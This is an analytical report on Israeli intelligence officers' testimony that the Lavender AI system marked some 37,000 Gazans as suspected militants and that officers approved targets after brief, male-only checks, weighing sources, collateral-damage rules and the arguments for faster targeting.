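# Israeli officers' testimony on seconds-long approval of Lavender-marked targets in Gaza

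## How Israel approved individual targets before and after 7 October 2023

Lavender is software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used in its war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), six Israeli intelligence officers described it as a machine that scores Gaza's residents by how likely they are to be militants. Four of them said that it had marked some 37,000 people, mostly suspected junior Hamas members. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that he spent about twenty seconds on each marked person and checked only that the person was a man. The IDF rejects this account. In its written response to the Guardian, it calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently.

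The argument is about one step in a longer procedure, and that procedure changed on the day the war began.

### Who published what

The testimony became public on 3 April 2024, when Abraham's article appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) reported the officers' accounts in the Guardian. The two articles share some quotations, so they are better read as one body of testimony than as two. The IDF posted a denial on its website, which The Washington Times (2024) reported the same day. On 7 April, according to UPI (2024), IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about suspected Hamas targets. In September, Human Rights Watch (2024) published a technical and legal analysis of four digital tools that the IDF uses in Gaza. On 26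 December, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reported in the New York Times on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. On 29 December, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems; it ran in the Washington Post and also in the NZ Herald. Most of these people are anonymous, so some may have spoken to more than one outlet.

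### Approval before the war

Before October 2023, the IDF used the term "human target" only for a senior militant whom its International Law Department allowed it to kill at home, even with civilians around him. Officers told Abraham that they marked such people very carefully because bombing a man at home often killed his family too.

The IDF calls building the case against such a person "incrimination". An officer had to cross-check evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, then find his address and contact details, and then establish in real time when he was at home. The list held only a few dozen names, so intelligence staff could work through it one person at a time.

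Approved targets went into a "target bank". Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, maintained one that gave precise coordinates for sites and people, down to the floor of an apartment building. Three people familiar with the work told Dwoskin that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. Five said that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate a proposed target before it entered the bank. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that the Guardian's sources remembered a similar process, in which several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off.

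Kingsley reports that the target bank held hundreds of militants and locations, while Abraham gives a figure of a few dozen. The two figures probably cover different things, since the bank also included rocket launchers, tunnels and other sites.

Sources disagree about how many civilians the IDF was willing to kill in strikes before 7 October 2023. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told Dwoskin that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Kingsley found that officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, could sometimes endanger up to five, and rarely had a limit of ten or more, although the actual toll was sometimes much higher. An intelligence source in +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, said that dozens of deaths were permitted in attacks on senior officials.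 The limit for low-ranking militants is less disputed. Abraham's sources said that the IDF had previously authorised no civilian deaths in strikes to assassinate them.

### The order of 7 October

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed up to 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. the IDF's leadership issued an order, first reported by Kingsley, that authorised mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of militants, including the lowest-ranking fighters, and sites that had never been a priority in earlier wars. Officers could risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. They could now bomb a low-ranking fighter at home among his relatives and neighbours, and needed a senior commander's authorisation only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or health facility.

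IDF protocols sort strikes into four levels by how many civilian deaths an officer may risk: none at Level Zero, up to five at Level One, up to ten at Level Two, and up to 20 at Level Three. From 7 October, Level Three was the standard. A senior officer explained to Kingsley that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

At 10:50 the following night, the high command issued another order, which allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described this as a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point whom the Times consulted, thought mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. The IDF removed the limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

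The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a militia allied with Hamas, illustrates how precautions weakened. When the IDF targeted his home in 2014, officers telephoned two neighbours with warnings and then dropped a small projectile on the roof, known as a "roof knock". Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. The 7 October order made roof knocks optional, and officers said that they became rare. On 10 October 2023 a jet bombed the house where al-Najjar was visiting his siblings, without warning, and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old boy. The IDF would have pursued a commander of his rank under the old rules too, so his case does not show how the choice of targets widened.

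The IDF acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but it had earlier told the Guardian that its legal policy on who is a lawful target had not changed during the war. Both statements can be true. The IDF holds that international humanitarian law makes any member of an organised armed group a lawful target. One of Abraham's more critical sources, an officer called A., agreed that killing any Hamas soldier is legal, but objected to the number of civilians whom officers could kill along with the soldier.

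That number, the collateral damage limit, moved several times. The table gives the limits for strikes on junior militants.

| Period | Civilians an officer could put at risk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | Abraham |
| From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 | Kingsley |
| First week of the war | 15, though officers "didn't really count" | B., in Abraham |
| After about a week | Five, then a higher number again | B., in Abraham |
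| From 5 November 2023 | More than ten only with special permission, if the militant posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry | Kingsley |
| By late January 2024 | More than ten only with special permission, in nearly all cases | Kingsley |

The accounts do not fully agree. Kingsley's chronology does not include B.'s temporary drop to five, and two of Abraham's other sources remembered a fixed number in the first weeks, one saying 15 and the other 20. Limits may have differed between operations rooms, but no source says so. The reports give similar opening figures. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, told Dwoskin that soldiers' testimonies pointed to about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member.

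The number of civilian deaths permitted was far higher for strikes on senior commanders. One of Abraham's sources said that the IDF authorised killing about 300 civilians to assassinate Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. The IDF denies setting such figures by category. It says that its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive.

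The order also allowed the IDF to attack tens of thousands of people, but it had vetted very few of them. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force went through much of the target bank within days. Five officers said that the IDF encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number of new targets each day. Intelligence units in the infantry divisions preparing to invade had very little time to locate many low-ranking militants. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked these militants before the war.

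### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The IDF turned to software to refill its list of targets. It has spoken openly about one system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which mainly recommends buildings and other sites. +972 Magazine divided Israel's targets in Gaza into four categories, which were tunnels, high-rises and public buildings, the family homes of suspected militants, and ordinary military targets such as rocket launchers. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. In a press release of 2 November 2023, the IDF credited the Gospel with helping it to bomb 12,000 targets. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). None of these totals is a count of people whom Lavender marked.

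According to the officers, Lavender lists people, but it overlaps with the Gospel. A strike on a militant's family home targets both a building and a named person, and Dwoskin describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that drew on estimates from various other algorithms.

Where's Daddy? is tracking software that alerts officers when a marked person enters their family home. Abraham's sources said officers entered several thousand people into programs of this kind in the first two weeks of the war, starting with Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank crews and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said they later entered everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 people in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but could not confirm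 further technical details.

### The steps from marking to strike

Put together, the officers' accounts give the following sequence for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war.

1. Lavender marks a person whose score is above a threshold.
2. An officer checks the marked person. According to Abraham's sources, this meant only the male check, that is, confirming that the person was a man, for instance by listening to a voice on a phone.
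3. An officer adds the name to Where's Daddy? or a similar program and waits for an alert that the person has come home.
4. Software estimates how many civilians are in the building, and the officer compares the result with the collateral damage limit.
5. The IDF chooses a munition. Three sources said that it used only unguided bombs on junior militants, in order to save more expensive ones; the IDF says that it selects the proper munition for each target and that the clear majority of those it uses are precision-guided.
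6. The air force bombs the house, sometimes hours after the last check of the target's location.

Some units worked in a different order. Kingsley describes a common method in which software first detected that a phone was near its owner's home address and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the recordings to decide whether they had found a wanted militant.

The fourth step, estimating how many people were in the building, is the best documented. The IDF divided Gaza into 620 blocks and compared phone use in each with its pre-war level to estimate what share of the residents remained. It then multiplied that share by the number of people who had lived in a building before the war. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten registered residents was counted as having five people in it. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley about this model.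 Human Rights Watch found data for the same 620 blocks in the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

The formula underestimates the number of people in a building when displaced families crowd into it. On 16 November 2023 the IDF hit a house in the Zeitoun district of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The IDF said it was aiming at a tunnel. Most of the neighbourhood had fled, so the formula would have produced an estimate of only a few people inside. In fact, 52 people were there, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead.

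The disputed check is the second step, the only one at which a human asks whether the marked person is a militant. The later steps concern where he is, who would die with him and which bomb to use. B. said that once he had confirmed that a marked person was a man, he had permission to bomb him, subject to the examination of collateral damage. His twenty seconds therefore cover only the identity check, while the whole process leading to a strike could take many hours.

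Before the war, individual targets went through an incrimination process that involved two sources, as well as a senior officer and a lawyer. The IDF maintains that an analyst must still examine targets independently. If the officers are right that this often did not happen, later steps were unlikely to reveal a mistake. In earlier wars Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said that the IDF dropped this procedure for junior militants to save time, and that they often did not know whether the bomb had killed the target.

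## The officers' account: twenty seconds and a check that the target was male

The twenty-second figure comes from one senior officer, B., who was called up immediately after 7 October and served in a target operations room. The claim that officers had to check only the sex of a suspected junior militant has wider support, since Abraham attributes it to "sources" in the plural. Either claim could be true without the other, because B. was describing how he worked and the sources what the IDF required.

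### What B. says he did

B. started from a name that Lavender had already marked and listened for a man's voice. If he heard one, he could pass the target on, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". He did dozens of these checks a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" and served only as a stamp of approval.

Abraham does not explain how B. heard the voice. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, so the voice probably came from the phone that Israeli intelligence had linked to the marked person. B. may have listened to live calls or to recordings.

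The twenty-second figure seems to be B.'s estimate of how long he usually spent on each target. He also said that a human had to verify the target for "just a few seconds", and none of the officers mentions an official time limit. At twenty seconds each, a single officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks, provided the audio was ready to play.

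Another of B.'s remarks is hard to reconcile with an individual check of any length. He said that the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses the officers had marked, and that "we didn't go through them one by one". He was probably talking about the next step, tracking, because he went on to say that officers put everything into automated systems and that a man became a target as soon as he was at home. Taken literally, though, the remark would mean that nobody checked some of the names, and another source's account gives this reading some support. He told Abraham that officers copied and pasted names from Lavender's lists into the tracking software, a practice they called "broad hunting", and he did not mention a check in between.

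### How one check replaced several

Abraham's sources said that the IDF had earlier used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool, and B. remembered that at first he and his colleagues did checks to make sure the machine "didn't get confused". He did not say what those checks were, so there is no way to tell how much the IDF gave up when it dropped them. About two weeks into the war, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists, after intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found nine in ten correct. B. did not date the change, saying that "at some point" officers came to rely on the automatic system and checked only that the target was a man.

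Before that approval, the IDF was already bombing people whom Lavender had marked, since B. remembered a limit of 15 civilians for each of them in the first week. If the dates are right, officers should still have been doing the fuller checks then. The sources disagree about what followed. E., another officer, said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, which would leave very little time for the reduced check.

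The sources said that after the approval, the army essentially asked officers to treat it as an order when Lavender marked someone as a Hamas militant. They said officers did not have to find out why Lavender had marked the person or look at the raw intelligence. The IDF denies this.

The "order" applied to a person's status. Once Lavender had classed someone as a militant, an officer was supposed to take that as settled, much as he would if a superior had decided it. Officers did not have to bomb everyone on the list, since later steps could still rule out a strike. C., who used several of the automated programs, said that when an attack did not go ahead, they moved on to the next of "another 36,000" names.

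The army kept the check of the target's sex because it believed that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice probably meant that the machine had made a mistake. The check could therefore give officers a reason to reject a target, but a man's voice was very little evidence that the machine had marked him correctly.

Other statements in the article are consistent with this account. One source who had used Lavender said the protocol let an officer go ahead without knowing for sure that the machine was right, because statistically it was fine. Another, who defended the practice, thought only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time. Neither mentions twenty seconds or listening to voices, but both describe a procedure in which nobody had to examine the evidence against an individual junior suspect, which is the more serious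 part of the allegation.

Abraham described the rule more narrowly in The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), an interview published later that month. He said that the protocol of checking only the target's sex applied "in certain areas of the I.D.F.", and that some of his more junior sources found it so outrageous that they "went against it" and checked a little more, because they knew they were killing civilians as targets. His article includes neither point.

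If the protocol covered only some areas, testimony from six officers cannot show what the rest of the IDF did. If junior officers could check more, the rule was in practice a minimum, and the time spent on a name depended on who was on shift. Abraham's phrase "went against it" suggests that extra checking was disobedience, which would match the instruction to treat a mark as an order. But if the rule was only a minimum, extra checking did not break it, and Abraham did not say whether anyone tried to stop these officers or punished them.

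In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast interview recorded well after the article, he said that the male check was the only supervision for many months, apart from the collateral damage calculation, and did not limit this to certain areas. His earlier, narrower account deserves more weight on this point because he gave it within weeks of publishing the testimony, in answer to a question about how much freedom commanders on the ground had. In the podcast, he was summarising two years of work in a few minutes.

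### How many officers support each claim

Abraham gives the number of officers behind only some of his claims. McKernan and Davies add that all six agreed on Lavender's importance.

| Claim | Officers who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the war | All six |
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four |
| The IDF used only unguided bombs on junior militants whom Lavender had marked | Three |
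| The IDF bombed a family home and the target turned out to be elsewhere | Three |
| Officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with each junior militant | Two, one for each figure |
| The male check was the only required check on junior militants | "Sources", including B. |
| Officers had to treat Lavender's decision as an order | "Sources" |
| Officers did fuller checks at first | B. |
| The check took about twenty seconds | B. |

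Abraham's article does not give an exact number of officers for either claim about what the IDF required, but that need not mean that few officers made them. In the podcast for +972 Magazine, Abraham said that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a point, often four or five, and more for a big claim. If he followed that practice here, at least three officers described the male check as the only requirement, but his article does not confirm this.

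Even in the introduction to his article, Abraham attributes the twenty seconds to one source, who was describing his own checks. The figure would have failed the same test if Abraham had presented it as the normal length of a check across the IDF.

Readers also can't easily tell how many different officers are speaking. Abraham identifies five of them by letter, A. to E., but elsewhere writes "one source" or "another source". The man who described copying and pasting names could be the sixth officer, or he could be C. or E. Several statements that seem to support one another may therefore come from the same person.

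Much of the account comes from B. He is the source for the twenty seconds, the pressure from superiors who shouted for more targets, the lowering of the threshold on days when targets ran short, and the phones that changed hands. If he misremembered, or if his operations room was unusual, much of the detail about the check would be unreliable. The total of 37,000 would still have support, because three other officers gave it too.

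### One officer or two

The Guardian took its headline from the sentence "The machine did it coldly". In Abraham's article, B. says this a few paragraphs before he describes spending twenty seconds on each target. In the Guardian, the two statements appear to come from different people, because McKernan and Davies attribute the first to "one intelligence officer who used Lavender" and the second to "another Lavender user". Their print version of 4 April attributes them the same way.

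Other outlets repeated whichever version they had read, so their reports don't help settle which is right. Common Dreams, an American news site, followed Abraham and attributed the twenty seconds to B., while Arab News followed the Guardian and cited two sources. Arab News also mistakenly attributed two officers' statements to a single source. One was B.'s complaint about superiors who shouted for targets, and the other was an officer's memory of an instruction to bomb whatever they could, which Abraham attributes to A.

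Abraham's version is more likely to be correct, because he did the interviews and assigned the letters. McKernan and Davies worked from material he shared, and may have turned one man into two, either by accident or to make a source who could go to prison harder to recognise. But Abraham had the same reason to disguise people and could have put two officers under one letter, so it is impossible to tell from the published texts whether there was one officer or two.

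Only one officer gave the figure of twenty seconds in either version, but the two versions portray him differently. McKernan and Davies write that their second user "questioned" whether the human role was meaningful, which makes him sound like a critic of the system. In Abraham's version, the officer, B., was largely content with it. He said that Lavender had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In that context, his remark that he added nothing as a human is closer to a description of an efficient process than to a confession, and he followed it by saying that this saved a lot of time.

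### How Abraham gathered the testimony

All six officers spoke to Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist and filmmaker based in Jerusalem, who gave the Guardian exclusive access to their testimony before publication. Arab News wrote that the sources "told The Guardian" about the pre-war process, which suggests that a second newspaper interviewed them, but McKernan and Davies are clear that the officers spoke to Abraham. The Guardian's journalists saw the material and thought it sound enough to print.

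Abraham told The New Yorker that the IDF had drafted all six after 7 October, that they belonged to its intelligence directorate, and that each had hands-on experience of programs like Lavender. One, presumably B, was more senior than the other five, who were "not extremely senior". The main strength of the testimony is that the officers were describing work they had done themselves in the preceding six months. But officers of fairly low rank would know what their superiors told them to do, not necessarily what the written directives said or what other units were doing. Abraham acknowledged a gap of this kind, estimating that he had uncovered about ten per cent of how the army used these systems and of who had authorised the protocols.

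He usually seeks out his sources himself. In the podcast for +972 Magazine, he described asking one person to introduce him to another until he reaches someone who knows the subject and has often never considered talking to a journalist. The conversations can last four to six hours, and he tells people from the start that most of what they say will not be published. The Lavender article therefore contains a small selection from long interviews, chosen by a reporter who says his investigations focus on exposing war crimes.

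In February 2024, weeks before his article came out, Abraham called for a ceasefire in Gaza while accepting a prize at the Berlin film festival for *No Other Land*, a documentary about the expulsion of a Palestinian community in the West Bank. He told The New Yorker that most of the six officers had spoken to him because they knew he was critical of the military and had criticisms of their own. An officer who had examined every target carefully and saw nothing wrong with the system would have had less reason to talk to him. Testimony from six people found this way can show that a practice existed where they worked, but it is poor evidence of how common the practice was.

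Abraham's article includes testimony favorable to the IDF, which is some evidence that he did not pick only the quotations that suited him. B. praises Lavender, and a second officer argues that in wartime a brief check is a reasonable use of scarce staff. The article also reports that all six sources agreed, to some degree, with the IDF's complaint that Hamas operates among civilians, and spoke of tunnels under hospitals and schools and of militants using ambulances.

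Abraham had no document to support the claims about the check, so his article relies entirely on the officers' memories for the twenty seconds and the confirmation that the target was male. He did have footage and slides from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre explained how a machine learns the characteristics of known militants and rates other people by their similarity to them. The lecture is good evidence that the IDF had a system of this type, but it doesn't support the claim that officers barely checked the results, because the commander told his audience that "people of flesh and blood" take the decisions in the end. Abraham argues in the podcast that the New York Times and the Washington Post later verified much of his reporting.

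### Why the officers talked

On the American news programme Democracy Now!, Abraham described his sources as people who were "shocked by committing atrocities". This is true of at least one officer, who had learned at 8 p.m. that a target was at home. The target and his family moved to another building before the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., when two other families with children were inside. The officer told Abraham that this incident made him want to give an interview. Apparently referring to the same case, Abraham told The New Yorker that the source felt better afterwards because he was no longer the only one who knew.

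B. had different reasons. He did not object to the software but to the number of deaths. He had come to see the policy of killing so many Palestinians as "disproportionate" and thought it also endangered Israelis, because the bereaved families of Gaza would make it much easier for Hamas to recruit in ten years' time. He said that a strike on a Hamas battalion commander on 2 December 2023, which the officers knew would kill more than 100 civilians, crossed "some red line" for him.

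B. thought that Lavender worked, so he had no motive to discredit it by exaggerating how little anyone supervised it. In that respect, his account of the check is easier to believe. He did have a motive to play down his own part, because if he was only a stamp of approval, then responsibility for a wrongly chosen man lies with the machine or with whoever decided to trust it. Some of the others made admissions that did not serve their own interests. One officer had added some 1,200 names to the tracking system, and another said that he or she had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of private homes.

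In the podcast for +972 Magazine, Abraham said that some of the soldiers who talk to him feel guilty about what they have seen or done, while others see nothing wrong with their work and are happy to explain it to a journalist. Many, including B., are somewhere in between. This mixture makes the testimony more credible, because critics and defenders of the system would tend to distort it in opposite directions, yet they agreed that officers did not investigate junior suspects individually.

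All the officers took a legal risk by speaking. Abraham told The New Yorker that his sources would go to prison if he gave details that identified them. People do not usually run that risk to tell an invented story. But anonymity also protected them from the consequences of exaggerating, since no colleague or commander could publicly dispute an unnamed officer's account of a particular shift.

Israeli law requires journalists to submit reports on intelligence matters to the military censor before publication. The censor can delete passages or block a report, and journalists may not reveal where the censor has intervened. Abraham said that the Lavender article had gone through this procedure like any other. In the podcast for +972 Magazine, he said that an officer usually telephones, goes through the text paragraph by paragraph and dictates what to remove. He added that having many witnesses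 helps, because if the censor removes two or three, enough remain to publish. The censor's approval does not confirm that the officers were telling the truth, since the censor's concern is with security. The procedure could explain some of the gaps in the account of the check, such as how B. came to hear the voices and what the earlier checks involved.

Abraham also cut details himself. Some officers remembered particular strikes, and even the names of family members they had helped to kill, but he told The New Yorker that he kept such cases vague to protect his sources. An outsider with a date, an address and a family name could have looked for the survivors and asked who the marked man was.

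## The case for a brief check on junior militants

Some of the people who described the brief check also defended it, at least partly. B. trusted the machine more than he trusted his colleagues' judgement. An unnamed officer told Abraham that junior militants were not worth an analyst's time. One person familiar with Lavender told Dwoskin that war justified cutting the verification work in half. Outside the IDF, supporters of its technology argue that faster targeting shortens wars. These arguments defend different checks, and some would not justify the one B. carried out.

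### A statistical rule or a grieving soldier

To explain his trust in Lavender, B. said that everyone around him, himself included, had lost someone on 7 October, and that the mood at first was "painful and vindictive". D., another officer Abraham interviewed, spoke of "hysteria in the professional ranks". An officer in that state may take every ambiguous phone call as evidence that the caller is a militant, and two officers may judge the same file differently. A statistical rule, which B. said "sets you to a certain norm and standard", gives the same evidence the same score whoever is on shift.

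Muhanad Seloom, a security scholar, makes a broader version of this case in War on the Rocks' *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (2025). He writes that software has no emotions and does not tire, and that Israel's earlier, human-led operations also killed many civilians. Civilians made up about 773 of the roughly 1,400 Palestinians killed in 2008–2009, and 1,462 of about 2,251 in 2014. These figures show that human selection does not guarantee restraint, but not that software would have done better, because the wars also differed in scale and in their rules, and Seloom blames permissive rules for much of the harm in Gaza.

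Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, made a similar point about the Gospel in *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from AFCEA, an American military communications association. He said that in past conflicts the IDF used up its best targets in three or four weeks, and its human teams then had to "settle" for weaker intelligence. With the Gospel, he said, the 200th target was essentially as good as the first.

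That consistency depends on a fixed threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, so they still settled for weaker intelligence. Emotion could also affect decisions that Lavender did not make. D. thought the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge", and B. recalled that the IDF took down four buildings when it knew the target was in one of them.

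An experiment offers some support for B.'s worry about his colleagues. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system. A reader who went through the paper's tables reported that more vengeful participants approved more strikes, in a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

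The main result is less helpful to B. Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. Soldiers with time to think do not seem to defer naturally to software. This is consistent with the officers' testimony, since they said the army had essentially told them to treat Lavender's mark as an order, which would remove the choice the experiment measured. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

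B.'s comparison is also too favorable to the machine. Before the war, the IDF relied on two independent sources, a senior officer, and a lawyer, rather than on one bereaved soldier. To measure what the IDF gave up, it would be fairer to compare the machine with a calm analyst who had a few hours, although few analysts were probably calm in October 2023.

There is little evidence on how Lavender's accuracy compares with a human officer's. Dwoskin reports that one internal audit found language-processing software less accurate than a human officer would have been, but the audit did not test Lavender. Lavender was right about nine times in ten in the IDF's sample, but there is no published human score for comparison. James Joyner, an American blogger, offered only an impression in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*. He found 90 per cent "wildly higher"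 than he would have guessed, and had a strong sense that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan were wrong considerably more often.

Even if Lavender was better than any available officer, B.'s argument would only justify using it to choose the names. The officer reviewed those names afterwards and could reject a marked person, but had no need to add anyone. Grief would probably make him reject too few people. At worst he would approve every man on the list, which is roughly what B. did. An officer's desire for revenge is therefore a reason to expect less from a fuller check, but not much of a reason to drop it, unless the time was needed elsewhere.

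### Scarce time and unimportant targets

The unnamed officer argued for only a brief check on junior militants because he thought that verifying them, unlike senior Hamas commanders, was not worth an intelligence officer's time. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he told Abraham. He accepted that the IDF would sometimes attack the wrong person and that civilians would die, and said that one had to be willing "to live with it".

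The numbers partly support him. Mimran told the Associated Press, in an investigation the Irish Examiner published as *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, that vetting one airstrike used to take up to 20 people at least a day. Jonathan Conricus, a former IDF spokesman, says in JINSA's *Israeli-deployed AI in Gaza likely helps IDF reduce civilian casualties, expert says* that without automation Israel would have to multiply its intelligence infrastructure, which is "not a viable option".

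According to Dwoskin, about 300 soldiers staffed the IDF's target centre around the clock early in the war, and vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. The table shows how long 300 people working eight hours a day would need to vet all 37,000 names.

| Work on each name | Time for 300 people |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 40 minutes |
| 3 minutes | Less than one day |
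| 1 hour | About 15 days |
| 5 hours | About 11 weeks |
| 20 people for a day | Nearly 7 years |

The old procedure was clearly impossible at this scale, but there were many options between seven years and 40 minutes. The estimates in the middle of the table are optimistic, because the same soldiers also had to vet the Gospel's recommendations and not all of them were analysts. However, they only had to examine the people whom the IDF was about to bomb, not the whole list, so an hour per person looks difficult but not absurd.

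The officer is right that an analyst who can check only one person should check the senior commander. The IDF was willing to kill far more civilians to reach a commander, so a mistake there could kill more people. But that does not justify giving a junior suspect almost no check. The benefit of checking him depends on how likely the mark is to be wrong, how likely the check is to reveal this, and how many people a mistaken strike would kill. His presumed rank has no bearing on the first two, or on whether a person marked by mistake is a civilian.

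Killing a correctly marked junior militant gains the IDF little because of his low rank, which weakens the case for the strike itself. One of Abraham's sources called such people "garbage targets" and was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a foot soldier. Killing many of them would gain more, since an army consists mostly of foot soldiers and thousands of them together would seriously threaten invading infantry. But each strike also puts another household at risk, so the harm adds up along with the gain.

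The IDF sometimes decided against striking a target because of his low value. One source said the army would spare a junior target who lived in a high-rise, because killing him there would take an expensive bomb that could hit a single floor. E. said the IDF stopped the mass bombing of junior militants mainly to save munitions in case of war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. "They don't attack these kinds of people at all anymore," E. said. If the IDF could skip these strikes to save bombs, it could presumably also have skipped some of them when it had no time to establish who the target was.

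Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, start from the same shortage of time and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The laws of war permit armies to attack enemy fighters but don't oblige them to, and armies have often held back only because they could not find and process every lawful target, a limit that software removes. As one remedy, the two consider limiting strikes that rely on such software to high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" would be hard to define, and that the rule might encourage the defending side to hide more of its fighters among civilians. He also says the argument is theoretical, and that nobody yet knows whether armies without these systems would destroy much less.

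### Half the work or none of it

One person who defended halving the work described a procedure that began with Lavender and continued with ordinary intelligence work. This person told Dwoskin that at the start of the war "they cut the work in half - which is okay ...", but objected that they then "sometimes cut all the work". Two people said that halving the work meant requiring one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to validate a prediction from Lavender.

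There is a reasonable case for a brief check. Israel had just been attacked and feared a second invasion, and a militant may kill someone while an analyst looks for another source. The law requires as much checking as is feasible in the circumstances, and less is feasible in an emergency.

Going from two sources to one is also much less dangerous than going from one to none. Suppose each independent source would expose a wrong mark four times in five. Out of 100 people marked by mistake, four would pass a check with two sources, and 20 would pass a check with one. With no corroboration, all 100 would pass, apart from any whom an officer rejected for another reason, such as a woman's voice. In this example, dropping the second source lets through 16 more mistakes, and dropping the remaining one lets through up to 80 more. Real sources are rarely fully independent, so the second would probably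 catch fewer mistakes than this, which strengthens the speaker's distinction.

This argument therefore supports a shorter check, but not the one B. described. Hearing a man's voice does not corroborate that he is a militant, and someone who objected to cutting all the work would presumably object to B.'s procedure.

The testimony also describes checks that loosened over time, whereas an emergency should produce its loosest checks at the beginning and better ones as the danger recedes. B. remembered fuller checks at first, Abraham's sources dated the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, and the person who spoke to Dwoskin said the halving came before the cases in which all the work disappeared. Israeli brigades were then preparing to enter Gaza, so commanders may have felt more urgency in late October than on October 8. But part of the hurry came from the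 IDF's own demand for targets. B. said his superiors shouted for more because the officers had finished the existing ones so quickly, which is different from having to stop a particular militant before he attacks.

### Whether faster targeting shortens wars

Blaise Misztal is vice-president for policy at the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a think tank that supports US-Israeli security cooperation. He told Dwoskin that the faster Israel can find and remove enemy capabilities, "the shorter a war is going to be", and the fewer the casualties. If he is right, a slow and careful check could lead to more deaths than it prevents, because people keep dying while the war lasts.

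In the article that JINSA republished from Fox News Digital, Misztal says that an analyst and then an IDF lawyer decide whether a target receives final approval. He wants speed with that human examination still in place, so he was not defending a twenty-second check. Anyone who uses his argument to defend the male check must also claim that the wars would be shorter even with many more of the wrong people on the list.

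The article cites one piece of evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties, an Associated Press analysis which found that the share of women and children among the dead fell sharply. But the IDF had by then tightened its collateral damage limits and, by the officers' account, stopped bombing junior militants at home en masse. One would expect the share to fall if those strikes had caused a large part of the civilian deaths.

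The war was already in its fifteenth month when Dwoskin's investigation appeared, and Seloom puts the Palestinian death toll at over 67,000 by October 2025. Sapir's *What the Pentagon Can Learn from the IDF* (2026) counts Gaza among the wars that have disproved the belief that superior arms bring a quick victory. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) warned that conflicts fought with AI could "drag on with ambiguous results". None of this refutes Misztal, since the war might have lasted even longer without the software.

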